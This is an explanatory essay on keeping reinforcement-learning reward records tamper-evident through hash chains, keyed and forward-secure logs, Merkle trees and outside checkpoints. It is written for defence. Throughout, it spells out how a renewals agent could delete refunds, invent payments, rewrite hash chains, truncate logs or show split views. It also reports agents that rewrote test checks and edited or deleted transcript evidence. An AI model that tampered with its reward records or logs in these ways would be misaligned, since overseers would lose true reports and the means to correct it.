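# Tamper-evident logging and separation of duties for protecting reward data

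## What reward data is and the ways it can be corrupted

Reward data is the stored record of outcomes from which a training system computes an AI agent's reward. An agent that sells subscriptions may learn from payment records, and one that repairs software may learn from a log of closed tickets. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on how well each one turned out, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. If the agent can alter or withhold the records used to compute that reward, or add false ones, training will reward it for successes that never happened.

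Banks, auditors and security engineers have long dealt with a similar problem, because employees who handle money often also keep the books. Their remedies include tamper-evident logging, which keeps records so that later changes can be detected, and separation of duties, which divides a process so that no single party can both commit and conceal a falsification. Most experience with these remedies involves human insiders. Evidence from AI agents is newer and more limited, so it matters whether a claim rests on evidence about humans or about AI agents.

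### How a recorded outcome changes behaviour

An agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. Many training methods adjust this rule directly. OpenAI's teaching page *Vanilla Policy Gradient* describes training as raising the probability of actions that lead to higher return (the total reward over one run at the task) and lowering the probability of the others.

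The arithmetic is easy to follow in a small case. Suppose a sales agent can open a conversation in two ways, by quoting the price or by asking what the customer uses the product for. Each opening $a$ has a score $H(a)$, and the policy turns scores into probabilities by $\pi(a) = e^{H(a)} / \sum_b e^{H(b)}$. After the agent takes action $A$ and receives reward $R$, the training step changes the score of $A$ by

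$$\Delta H(A) = \alpha\,(R - \bar{R})\,(1 - \pi(A)),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward so far. The score of the other opening moves the opposite way. With equal scores, $\alpha = 0.1$ and an average reward of 0.76, a reward of 1 raises the score by 0.012 and a reward of 0 lowers it by 0.038. A large model has billions of adjustable weights in place of two scores, but the reward still enters as a bare number. No term in the formula refers to the customer or the payment. Whoever turns a recorded 0 into a 1 turns a push away from the action into a push towards it.

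A small simulation suggests how much damage this can do. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares agents on a grid puzzle with and without an extra, free action that reset their reward signal. All 20 training runs solved the puzzle without the reset, but only 4 of 20 did with it. The paper calls the result "wireheading-like"; wireheading is an agent's seizure of its own reward signal. Late in training, however, the agents used the reset on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice. The result is therefore better evidence that access to the reward signal impairs learning than that agents seek such access.

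### The reward pipeline, followed through one record

The reward pipeline turns an event in the world into a training update through five steps: capture, storage, attribution, reward calculation and training. For example, a hypothetical company sells annual software subscriptions and uses an agent to handle 1,000 renewals a day. The agent writes to customers whose plans are about to lapse, answers their questions and, if they agree, sends the billing system a request to charge their cards. It earns a reward of 1 for each renewal if the payment goes through and is not refunded within 30 days, and 0 otherwise. Of each day's 1,000 customers, 800 pay, and 40 of those receive refunds within 30 days. Accurate records therefore give a total reward of 760, or an average of 0.76 per renewal.

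One finished record looks like this:

| Field | Value | System that writes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renewal | R-0417 | Billing system |
| Agent session | S-88213 | Agent platform, the software that runs the agent |
| Payment | 120 dollars, 3 August, 10:42 | Payment processor, through the event collector |
| Refund | None by 2 September | Payment processor, through the event collector |
| Session credited | S-88213 | Attribution job |
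| Reward | 1 | Reward job |

Capture turns the event into data. The payment processor, an outside firm that moves the money, sends a notice to the billing system, and a small program called the event collector copies that notice into a row. Refunds begin at the company's support desk and reach the collector by the same route. Capture can be much simpler. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code editor plugin that reports `accepted=True` when a programmer presses Tab to take a suggestion, and `accepted=False` when ten seconds pass without a Tab press or the programmer makes other edits. That value becomes the reward, and the plugin is its only source.

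The records are stored in the company's database. Because the reward depends on what happens over 30 days, the database holds about 30,000 unfinished records at any time, and anyone with write access can alter them. The attribution job then credits each payment to an agent session, which takes some judgement because a customer may talk to the agent twice and then renew through the website. Next, the reward job applies the rule (payment present, no refund, 30 days elapsed), using a table that lists which refund codes count. Finally, the training system reads the rewards alongside the session transcripts and updates the agent's weights.

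Real pipelines have the same structure. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe one at the code editor company Cursor that can ship a retrained model every five hours. They warn that a model can learn to exploit each point where the pipeline's parts connect.

### Four kinds of corruption

Alteration, the simplest form of corruption, means changing or deleting a row already in storage. An agent with write access to the database could delete the 40 refunds, and the reward job would then issue 800 rewards instead of 760. The agent would have to repeat this for every day's renewals, and a backup or earlier copy may still hold the deleted rows.

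Omission happens before storage. The refund takes place but no row is recorded, perhaps because the agent sends the money back through an old payment account that the event collector does not read. The database looks the same as it would after a deletion, but no earlier version contains the row, so a defence that compares versions will find nothing. An agent can also omit failures as a group. If it could keep the 200 unpaid renewals out of the system, its average would rise from 0.76 to 0.95, even though every stored row would be true.

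An agent makes a false entry when it records something that did not happen. If it can send messages to the event collector, it can post a payment notice for each of the 200 customers who declined, raising the day's total to 960. These rows are well formed and nobody changes them afterwards, so a check for later changes will pass all of them.

A rule change alters the code or tables that turn rows into reward, without changing the rows themselves. The agent might shorten the refund window from 30 days to 3, or mark the most common refund code as one that does not count. One such edit can have the same effect as deleting 40 rows a day, and it lasts until somebody notices it.

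This can happen without the agent planning it. If the agent accidentally uses the old payment account once, the refund goes unrecorded, the session gets a reward of 1, and the training step makes the agent slightly more likely to use that account again. A software fault that loses refunds would have the same effect on what the agent learns.

An agent can also earn reward in a way the designer did not intend without corrupting any records. It could tell customers that a refund takes six weeks of paperwork, so that the 40 give up. The payments are real, no refund occurs, the rows are accurate, and the reward job applies its rule correctly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls this reward gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in what the designer chose to reward, and distinguishes it from reward tampering, where the agent interferes with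 the process that computes the reward. Gaming requires a better reward, while the paper suggests that tampering may require stronger software and hardware around the reward.

The boundary between gaming and tampering can be narrow. An agent that talks a customer out of a refund is gaming, while one that lets the refund happen but keeps it out of the database is tampering. Either way, the agent earns 800 rewards. An auditor who compared the database with the bank statements would catch the tampering but not the gaming, because the gamed records would match the statements.

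### Tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, gave formal definitions that divide rule changes from the other three corruptions. They write the reward the agent receives at time $t$ as

$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta^R_t).$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta^R_t$ is the reward function in force at that moment. In the renewals example, that function is the code and tables of the attribution and reward jobs. The function the designer intended is $\Theta^R_*$, and the intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta^R_*)$. The subscript in $\Theta^R_t$ allows the working function to change from one step to the next, and the agent's own action can be a cause. A designer expects the working function to match the intended one under certain conditions, such as the agent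 leaving the code alone. Reward function tampering is influence by the agent that makes those conditions fail.

Their example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, so a diamond should count +1 and a rock −1, but the agent can flip either value by standing on a particular tile. A standard agent gets the most reward by setting both values to +1 and pushing everything into the goal area.

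Tampering with inputs needs one more piece. A reward function usually has no direct access to the world and works from an observation,

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t),$$

where $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the facts relevant to the task turn into what the reward function reads. In the simplest case the reward becomes $R(O_t; \Theta^R_t)$. Input tampering occurs when the agent pushes $\Theta^O_t$ outside its intended range. In the grid, the agent sticks pictures of diamonds over its own camera lens. For the renewals agent, $O_t$ is the set of rows that the reward job reads, and $\Theta^O_t$ covers capture and storage. Alteration, omission and false entries are all input tampering, then, and a rule change is reward function tampering. The discouraged customers fit neither definition, since the agent collects those rewards without touching $\Theta^O_t$ or $\Theta^R_t$.

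Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that where the line falls depends partly on what one counts as the reward function. The attribution table could go on either side, but we group it with the reward function here because it helps turn records into reward.

They conclude that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal (a step worth taking because it brings more reward) to tamper in either way. They say "may" because their causal diagrams can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one. When an agent and its reward function rely on the same observation, corrupting it deprives the agent of information it needs for its work, which weakens the incentive. The invented company lacks this protection because its renewals agent doesn't use refund rows when it talks to customers, so falsifying them doesn't hinder its work.

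The analysis models agents that learn while they act. The researchers expected it to extend to training on stored data, which is closer to the renewals pipeline, but did not work out that extension. They also wrote in 2021 that agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. That judgement is now dated. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports a language model that rewrote its own test function so that it always passed, though that study's researchers had given the model write access to study this behaviour.

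Everitt and colleagues doubted that isolating or encrypting the reward process would work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. They preferred agents with no incentive to tamper, such as one that judges its future plans by its current reward function and so gains nothing by changing its future one. They left turning such designs into practical training methods to later work. A company that trains an ordinary agent still has to protect its records, and their doubt is a good reason to want defences that expose breaches as well as ones that try to stop them.

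### What a safeguard can promise

Security engineers call a system tamper-evident if someone can detect a change afterwards, even though the system does not prevent it, and tamper-resistant if the system makes the change hard or impossible. *Blockchain in the Government Technology Fabric* (2019) uses both terms for blockchains, ledgers of which many parties hold copies, because participants can detect changes to existing records and a dishonest minority would find illegitimate changes prohibitively costly to make. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its glossary entry *blockchain* that the cryptographic link from each block of records to the previous one makes the ledger tamper-evident, and that the ledger becomes tamper-resistant as new blocks are added.

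Most tamper-evident designs rely on a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. If the data changes, so does the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct other data with the same hash. *Security and Privacy for Healthcare Blockchains* (2021) explains that if a newly computed hash of the stored data differs from the hash of the original, someone has changed the data. This check works only if the original hash is stored where the person or agent changing the data cannot access it.

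A matching hash shows that a row has not changed since it was hashed, but not that the row was true to begin with. Auditors use the term completeness to mean that every relevant event has a record, which an omitted refund would violate. They use occurrence to mean that every recorded event happened, which an invented payment would violate. A database can fail both tests even if every hash in it matches.

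A practice can be judged by which of the four corruptions it prevents, which it reveals, and whom or what the company has to trust for it to work. Suppose the company hashes each day's new rows at midnight and sends the result to an outside accountant. This prevents none of the corruptions, but it reveals any change made to those rows after midnight, provided somebody compares the hashes. It does not reveal the refund that never reached the collector or the 200 invented payments, because the rows were already wrong when they were hashed. Nor does it reveal a shortened refund window, unless the company also hashes the reward job's code and tables. The company has to trust the accountant, the program that computes the hash, and everything that handled the rows before midnight.

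## Hash-chained logs kept on one machine

A hash taken at midnight leaves the day's rows exposed until midnight. A hash chain narrows that gap by hashing each record as it enters the log, together with the hash of the record before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, i,\, m_i).$$

Here $m_i$ is the $i$-th record, $H$ is the hash function, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Each hash feeds into the next, so the latest hash depends on all the records so far and on their order.

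### Four records, one edit

Suppose the renewals company adds each record to a log once its 30 days are up. The table shows four of these records with made-up four-character hashes. A real hash from SHA-256, a common hash function, has 64 characters.

| $i$ | Record $m_i$ | Stored hash $h_i$ | Hash after an edit to record 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | R-0417, paid, no refund, reward 1 | 9c41 | 9c41 |
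| 2 | R-0418, paid, refunded, reward 0 | 27be | e05d |
| 3 | R-0419, paid, no refund, reward 1 | b813 | 61fa |
| 4 | R-0420, not paid, reward 0 | 4da6 | c772 |

To check the log, the company recomputes each hash from the record and the previous entry's stored hash. Suppose the agent changes only record 2, to "no refund, reward 1". Entry 1 passes. For entry 2, the company computes $H(\text{9c41}, 2, m_2')$, where $m_2'$ is the edited record, and gets e05d. The log holds 27be, so the check fails at entry 2.

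The agent can fix that mismatch by writing e05d over 27be. Entry 2 then passes, but entry 3 fails, because its hash now comes out as 61fa and the log still holds b813. If the agent replaces b813 too, the failure moves to entry 4. Once the agent has replaced the fourth hash, the whole log verifies, and the refund no longer appears in it.

The chain therefore detects a changed record only if whatever changed it couldn't also rewrite everything after it. That covers a faulty disk or a careless script, and perhaps an agent with access to one table and not the others. An agent with write access to the whole log can recompute the hashes from the changed record onward, which takes very little computing even for a month's 30,000 renewals. Only a copy of the old final hash, 4da6, kept somewhere the agent can't reach, would expose the rewrite.

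This chain also doesn't cover edits made during the 30-day wait before a record enters it. To cover those edits, the company would have to chain the payment and refund notices themselves as they arrived.

The work of checking a hash chain grows in proportion to its length. Maniatis and Baker point out in *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* that confirming a record near the start of a chain requires computing every hash from there to the end. At 1,000 renewals a day, that is about 365,000 hashes after a year, which is easily manageable. The work becomes a burden for logs with billions of entries, and tree-structured logs avoid most of it.

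### Cutting off the end

An agent doesn't need to recompute any hashes if it only wants to remove the latest records. If it deletes entry 4, the log is the same as it was before entry 4 was added, and all three remaining hashes are correct. In the example, this removes an unpaid renewal and raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.67. Every prefix of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a checker who doesn't know how many entries to expect can't tell whether any were deleted from the end.

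In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) describe their software for screening plans to edit human genomes, including plans drafted by AI agents. The software keeps a hash-chained log of its decisions. In the released version, the same administrator controls the log and the program that verifies it. They acknowledge that this administrator could truncate the log by deleting its latest entries, or change an earlier entry and recalculate all the hashes that follow. They conclude that the chain detects accidental corruption and tampering by parties without special privileges, but not a rewrite by a privileged party.

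Ali and colleagues' remedy is to have the verifier keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere separate from the log. The verifier can then detect a rewrite from the hash and a truncation from the count. BioFirewall's verification step accepts both values, and the release includes a hook for publishing the hash to an outside store, but Ali and colleagues do not run such a store. They also did not test the log against a hostile agent. Their threat model assumes that the adversary cannot write to the log, and their attack tests targeted the screening decision. Their account is useful for understanding what follows from the log's design, but it provides no evidence of how often agents would try to exploit it.

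### Adding a secret key

The rewrite worked because anybody can compute a hash. A message authentication code (MAC) is a keyed hash. It takes a secret key as an extra input, and nobody can feasibly produce the right output, called a tag, without that key. If the company stores a tag $z_i = \text{MAC}_K(h_i)$ beside each entry, an agent that can write to the log but doesn't know $K$ can't compute a valid tag for an altered record. BioFirewall's log offers this as an option.

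The program that writes the log needs the key, however, so the key is usually kept on the same machine. If the renewals agent took over that machine and read $K$, it could rewrite the log from entry 1 and give every entry a correct tag. BioFirewall has a similar problem in a different component, because it signs each approved plan with a development key kept in the same process as the screening software. Ali and colleagues say that such a signature shows only that nobody without access to that process has altered the approval, and that a real deployment needs a key held outside the process and a verifier that cannot sign.

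### Replacing the key after every entry

Forward security limits what an intruder can do with a stolen key. The logging machine uses each key for one entry, computes the next key from it with a one-way function, and erases the old one. An intruder who steals the current key can easily compute later keys but can't recover earlier ones, because reversing the function is infeasible.

Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee, who set out the idea for audit logs in a technical report of 1997, with first defining this kind of protection. Bellare and Yee changed the key once per time period, numbered the entries within the period, and closed it with an entry that gave their total. The better-known version comes from Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, and they published it in a journal as *Secure Audit Logs to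 Support Computer Forensics* (1999). They combined a hash chain with a new key for every entry. Leaving out the encryption that also hides the contents of the log, each entry involves three steps:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, m_i), \qquad z_i = \text{MAC}_{A_i}(h_i), \qquad A_{i+1} = H(A_i).$$

The logging machine then destroys $A_i$. Before the log starts, the logging machine shares the first key with a trusted machine elsewhere, which can derive all the later keys and check every tag.

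Suppose the agent takes over the logging machine just after the machine has written entry 3 and moved on to key $A_4$. The agent then tries to remove the refund from entry 2. It can edit the record and recompute $h_2$ and $h_3$, but it can't compute new tags for them because $A_2$ and $A_3$ are no longer on the machine. The old tags don't match the new hashes, so when the trusted machine checks the log tag by tag, it finds the first failure at entry 2.

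Entry 4 and everything after it have no such protection. The agent holds $A_4$ and can derive the later keys, so it controls what the log contains from then on. Schneier and Kelsey regarded this as a limit on any security measure, since an attacker who controls a machine can make it write anything. They added in a footnote that an intruder who arrives after the machine has written an entry but before it has replaced the key gets the key for that entry. If the agent had broken in a fraction of a second earlier, it would have obtained $A_3$ and could have forged entry 3.

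This protection depends on the machine erasing every copy of its old keys. If a backup or memory snapshot preserved $A_1$, an intruder who found it could derive every later key and forge the whole log.

It also depends on how the company checks the log. Ma and Tsudik describe a delayed detection attack, which works if the checker follows the hash links and then verifies only the final tag. Schneier and Kelsey's procedure for a verifier who reads the log before the trusted machine has its own copy checks the log this way. The agent edits entry 2, recomputes the hashes, leaves the old tags on entries 2 and 3, and writes entry 4 with a correct tag under $A_4$. The links hold and the last tag is valid, so the log passes. A later check of every tag would reveal the change, but by then the company may have trained a model on the false record. A company that uses such a log for reward data should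 check all the tags before each training run.

Schneier and Kelsey designed the scheme for machines with poor connections, such as electronic wallets that only occasionally contact a bank. With a reliable link, they noted, a machine can send each entry to the trusted machine as it creates it. The servers in a reward pipeline normally have such a link, so forward security mainly protects entries they have not yet sent, including any that pile up when the link fails. The same limits apply to newer designs for AI agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes tamper-evident audit trails for agents that use tools over long tasks, explicitly adopts Schneier and Kelsey's boundary between what happens before and after a break-in.

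### Truncation again, and a single tag for the whole log

Forward security doesn't stop the agent from deleting entries at the end of the log. After the break-in, it can delete entries 2 and 3 and leave entry 1 with its genuine tag. Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to detect missing entries at its next contact. Ma and Tsudik objected that it can do so only if it has the expected number of entries, and most logs record events as they happen, at no fixed rate. They found the same weakness in Bellare and Yee's scheme.

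After the cut, the agent can't add new valid entries, because the next one would need $A_2$, so the log would have to stop at entry 1. How noticeable this is depends on how often and how regularly entries arrive. A log that records 1,000 renewals a day would look wrong at once if it stopped before noon. In a log that holds only refunds, which arrive about 40 a day at irregular times, the loss of the last three might look like a quiet afternoon.

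In *Forward-Secure Sequential Aggregate Authentication* (2007), Ma and Tsudik introduced a technique that removes the opportunity, and they later applied it to logs. Instead of storing a tag for each entry, the machine folds each new tag into a running total:

$$\mu_i = H(\mu_{i-1},\, \text{MAC}_{A_i}(m_i)).$$

The machine keeps only the latest $\mu$ and erases the previous total, the individual tag and the key. After entry 3, it holds $\mu_3$ and $A_4$. To pass off a two-entry log as complete, the agent would need $\mu_2$, which it can't extract from $\mu_3$ without reversing the hash. The agent can either keep all three entries or produce a log that fails the check.

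An opening entry, arranged in advance with the trusted machine, prevents an intruder from deleting everything and claiming that no log ever existed. A closing entry distinguishes a log that ended properly from one that an intruder halted.

Anyone who can check a MAC can also forge it, because both tasks need the same key. Ma and Tsudik therefore keep two running totals under separate keys, one for everyday verifiers and one for the trusted machine, so that a dishonest verifier can't forge a log that the trusted machine would accept. They also offer versions based on digital signatures, which anyone can check without a secret. They built prototypes of three, but Hartung (2017), in *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, later broke two of them and found flaws in their security proofs. The third was the slowest of the three on Ma and Tsudik's laptop, taking 30 milliseconds to sign an entry and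 five and a half minutes to check 10,000. That would be fast enough for the renewals company, since signing a day's 1,000 records would take half a minute.

The bigger drawback for reward data is that a failed check tells the company that something among its 30,000 records is wrong, but not which record. Keeping old tags in the log would help to locate the change, but it would also make truncation possible again, because the agent could delete recent entries and present an old tag as the current one. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) show that this attack always succeeds against KennyLoggings, an earlier system that stores its tags unencrypted. Their system, Nitro, periodically saves a copy of the running tag, encrypted with a value that the machine then discards. An auditor who knows the starting secrets can find the last saved tag that still matches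 and trust the original entries up to that point.

### Speed, lost entries and the unprotected interval

Nitro records system calls, the requests that programs make to an operating system to open a file, start a process or send data. A busy server makes these calls at a high rate, which exposes two problems that are easy to miss at small scale.

One weakness is the delay between an event and its protection, which Zhao and colleagues call the tamper window. Many loggers queue events and save them a little later. Earlier researchers had shown that an attacker who gains full control quickly enough can alter the queue before the evidence of the break-in leaves it. Nitro computes each event's tag immediately, inside the operating system kernel, and replaces the key straight afterwards. The keys that covered the attack's first steps should therefore be gone by the time the attacker has full control.

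The entry can then wait in memory. Nitro empties its first buffer every 200 milliseconds and its second buffer once a second, so an entry may take over a second to reach the disk. An attacker could still destroy it during that time, but the next check would show the loss. Zhao and colleagues give no measured time for the brief interval before the tag exists, but they assume it is too short for an attacker to exploit.

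The other problem is that an overloaded logger drops entries. Zhao and colleagues ran four loggers under heavy load and measured the share of log data that each lost. QuickLog2 is an earlier tamper-evident system, eAudit is a fast logger with no cryptographic protection, and eAudit-SEC is eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added. Three of their seven tests give the range:

| Logger | Tamper-evident | Simulated mail server | Repeated reads and writes | Compiling the Linux kernel |
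| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 93.9% lost | 98.0% lost | 30.9% lost |
| eAudit-SEC | Yes | 35.7% lost | 52.1% lost | 9.8% lost |
| eAudit | No | 1.9% lost | 4.9% lost | 0.0% lost |
| Nitro | Yes | 0.4% lost | 2.2% lost | 0.0% lost |

The extra processor time varied as widely. QuickLog2 added between 16% and 895% to the time the test programs needed by themselves. Nitro improved on existing loggers by a factor of 10 to 25 in the stress tests and 2 to 10 in everyday workloads such as web browsing. The comparison between eAudit and eAudit-SEC is perhaps the most instructive, because it shows what can happen when engineers add cryptography to a logger that wasn't designed for it.

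Lost entries matter for reward data because an event that disappears before the logger hashes it leaves no gap in the chain. An agent that could flood the logger might make it drop inconvenient events without altering any of them. The company's outcome log records one renewal every 86 seconds, so it is in no danger of being flooded. The risk arises if the company also logs everything that happens on the agent's machine, which it might want to do to investigate a suspicious reward.

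Zhao and colleagues also replayed two known intrusions, 20 times each, with tampered logs. Nitro detected the alteration every time and recovered the untouched entries. Both intrusions resemble a conventional attacker covering their tracks. The cryptography should work equally well against an AI agent, since it depends on which keys the intruder holds. The assumption that attackers are too slow to exploit the interval before signing is less certain to hold for an agent.

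### A proposed log format for AI agents

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) applies the basic chain to AI agents. It is an individual draft, not a standard, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone may submit such a draft, and the IETF asks readers to cite drafts only as work in progress. Sharif posted this one on 29 March 2026, with an expiry date of 29 September.

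The draft specifies a record for each thing an agent does, such as calling a tool, making a decision, delegating work or referring a matter to a person. Every record must include the agent's identity, its software version, the session, the time, the type of action and the outcome. Another field rates how thoroughly the agent has proved its identity, from L0 for no verification to L4. For privacy, the format stores hashes of the agent's inputs and outputs instead of the originals. A field called `prev_hash` links the records into a chain by storing the SHA-256 hash of the previous record, computed after the software has put that record into a standard layout. To verify a session, a checker recomputes each hash in the chain, confirms that the timestamps never run backwards, and checks any signatures.

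For the renewals company, such a log could help establish which session dealt with which customer. It would not replace the payment records, because "success" in this format means that the agent's action finished as intended, and an agent can successfully send a message to a customer who never pays. If the agent's own software fills in the outcome, the entry may also be false when written.

The draft's optional signatures do not prevent an agent with access to its private key from rewriting an old session and signing it again. The agent's key signs each record, and the signing procedure does not replace that key between entries. A signature can still show an outsider that the record came from the holder of the key.

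In this format, each `prev_hash` covers the record before it, so no hash covers the last record in a session. Without a signature, someone could edit that record and the chain would still verify. Each session also starts a new chain with an empty `prev_hash`, so deleting a whole session doesn't break any other chain. An agent that could delete stored sessions might remove all 200 of a day's conversations with customers who didn't pay, and the chains of the other 800 conversations would still verify.

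## Tree-structured logs and checkpoints held by outsiders

In Sharif's format, each session has its own chain, so an agent that deletes a whole session leaves no broken links. A Merkle tree can make such a deletion detectable by placing every record under a single hash. An outsider who holds that hash can check one record, or check that the log has only grown, without reading the other records.

### A tree over eight renewals

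Suppose the renewals company has eight finished records, R-0417 to R-0424, and numbers them 1 to 8. It hashes each record, then hashes neighbouring pairs of the results, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. In the table, $h_{1:4}$ is the hash that covers records 1 to 4.

| Level | Hashes |
| --- | --- |
| Single records | $h_1,\ h_2,\ h_3,\ h_4,\ h_5,\ h_6,\ h_7,\ h_8$ |
| Pairs | $h_{1:2} = H(h_1, h_2)$, and likewise $h_{3:4},\ h_{5:6},\ h_{7:8}$ |
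| Fours | $h_{1:4} = H(h_{1:2}, h_{3:4})$ and $h_{5:8} = H(h_{5:6}, h_{7:8})$ |
| Root | $h_{1:8} = H(h_{1:4}, h_{5:8})$ |

The root depends on every record, so editing any record changes the root. A checkpoint is a short signed summary of the log at one moment. Here it contains the root, the number of records and the time.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log. Say an accountant holds the root and wants to check record 2, the refunded renewal R-0418. The company sends the record $m_2$ and three hashes: $h_1$, $h_{3:4}$ and $h_{5:8}$. The accountant hashes the record to get $h_2$ and works upwards:

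$$h_{1:2} = H(h_1, h_2), \quad h_{1:4} = H(h_{1:2}, h_{3:4}), \quad h_{1:8} = H(h_{1:4}, h_{5:8}).$$

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, the log contains R-0418 exactly as the company presented it. To pass off an altered record, someone would have to find substitute hashes that lead to the same root, which isn't feasible.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose the accountant's checkpoint dates from when the log held six records, so its root is $H(h_{1:4}, h_{5:6})$. The log now holds eight. The company sends $h_{1:4}$, $h_{5:6}$ and $h_{7:8}$, and the accountant makes two comparisons:

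$$H(h_{1:4}, h_{5:6}) = \text{old root}, \qquad H(h_{1:4}, H(h_{5:6}, h_{7:8})) = \text{new root}.$$

If the agent has edited record 2 in the meantime, $h_{1:4}$ has changed. The original value reproduces only the old root and the edited value reproduces only the new one, so no single set of three hashes passes both comparisons. The agent also can't hide a deletion from the end of the log, because a log of five records cannot extend a log of six.

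Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log of $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) records, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The renewals company would take nearly three years to accumulate that many records. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) presents the structure as a way to convince readers who suspect an operator of omitting records or removing them later.

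### A logger that nobody trusts

A hash chain supports the same two checks, but only if the checker recomputes every link. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach estimated that a chain might need an 800 MB trace to prove that one event was in a log of 80 million. Their prototype needed only 3 KB for the same proof. It used a history tree, which is a Merkle tree that grows with each event. The logger can reproduce any earlier root by treating later events as empty.

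Crosby and Wallach also used a stricter threat model. They never trust the logger, whereas Schneier and Kelsey trust the logging machine until somebody breaks into it. Clients create the events and auditors check the log. Each client needs to be honest only while it submits an event, and at least one auditor must be honest. After every event the logger returns a signed root, which the client immediately forwards to the auditors. If the client later helps the logger try to rewrite that event, the auditors already hold a root that doesn't match the altered log.

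In the renewals pipeline, the client would be the program that writes finished records to the log. An agent that controlled this program could log anything. Crosby and Wallach list this among their design's limitations.

They also insisted that a log is tamper-evident only if somebody audits it. If the company compares checkpoints on the first of each month, an agent that knows the schedule could show the training job a falsified log on the 10th and restore the original before the next comparison. Every root the logger issues therefore needs some chance of being audited, and the logger must not be able to predict which ones will be. For reward data, auditors should always check the root behind each training run.

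Crosby and Wallach generated their 80 million events by repeating four days of system messages from 11 university machines 20 times. On a desktop computer from 2007, one processor core added 1,750 events a second and spent 83% of its time on digital signatures. Moving the signatures to other machines raised the rate to 10,500 events a second. The logger produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for the latest 5 million events, but only 30 a second for events scattered across the whole log, probably because it had to fetch old entries from disk. The hardware and signature scheme are obsolete, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Even at 30 proofs a second, the logger could produce proofs for a month's 30,000 renewals in under 17 minutes.

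### Why a checkpoint has to leave the building

An agent with full control of the log server can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain and sign the new root. Certificate Transparency's explanatory page *Verifiable data structures* warns that an auditor without old roots has no way to detect such a rebuild. The company therefore has to send its checkpoints somewhere neither the agent nor anyone using the company's administrator accounts can alter them.

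There is now some evidence that AI agents interfere with records of their own activity. In 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated and documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence, with limited success at spoofing tool calls. These records were transcripts, not reward data, but an agent's reward records may sit on machines that are just as exposed. Brömme concludes that evidence about agents should not depend only on records inside an environment they can influence. An outside commitment, he adds, protects only what was captured and committed before the tampering.

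That condition leaves new entries unprotected until the next checkpoint is sent. If the company sends a checkpoint every hour, about 42 renewals (1,000 divided by 24) enter the log between checkpoints, and an agent in control of the server can rewrite all of them before anyone outside holds a commitment to them. About ten of the 42 would be failures, since 240 of every 1,000 renewals earn no reward. An agent that broke in once, shortly before a checkpoint, could change those ten to successes, and one that kept its access could do the same every hour. Each checkpoint would then commit the company to the falsified version.

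Oprea and Bowers, in *Authentic Time-Stamps for Archival Storage*, designed a scheme with the same kind of window for companies that must preserve documents. Their adversary is an employee with administrator access. A local server periodically sends a digest of perhaps 32 bytes to a trusted outside party, and protection begins when the digest arrives. They considered this adequate because a document's value usually becomes clear only after the company has archived it, and an employee is unlikely to predict which emails will prove incriminating. This reasoning applies poorly to reward data. The agent loses its reward as soon as a refund happens, so an agent inclined to hide refunds would know at once which record to change. Short intervals between digests therefore matter more for reward data than for an archive.

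### Timestamps and the split view

A timestamping authority is probably the simplest outsider to use. The company sends it a root, and the authority returns a signed statement of that root and the time. Anyone with the authority's public key can later confirm that the root existed by then, and the authority never sees the records. Haber and Stornetta proposed practical methods for this in the early 1990s. They linked timestamps by hashes, which reduced the need to trust the service. RFC 3161, an internet specification from 2001, defines the format that many authorities now use for their signed statements. *Mandato* (2026), a proposed system for logging AI agents' actions, timestamps its Merkle roots in this format.

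A timestamp shows that a root existed, but not that it was the only one. An agent could prepare two versions of the hour's log, one with the refunds and one without, and obtain a valid timestamp for each. It could then give the complete version to the accountant and the other to the training job. Showing different logs to different readers is called a split view. Each version has valid inclusion proofs for its own entries and can grow for months with valid consistency proofs. The difference can be detected only if the accountant's checkpoint is compared with the training job's.

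Crosby and Wallach suggested that auditors share checkpoints with each other, or that the logger publish them where everyone sees the same ones. Another remedy uses witnesses, parties outside the operator's control that co-sign checkpoints. A witness keeps the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only after verifying a consistency proof between the two. An honest witness that has signed a log containing the refund for R-0418 will therefore refuse to sign a version without it. The training job accepts only checkpoints with enough witness signatures.

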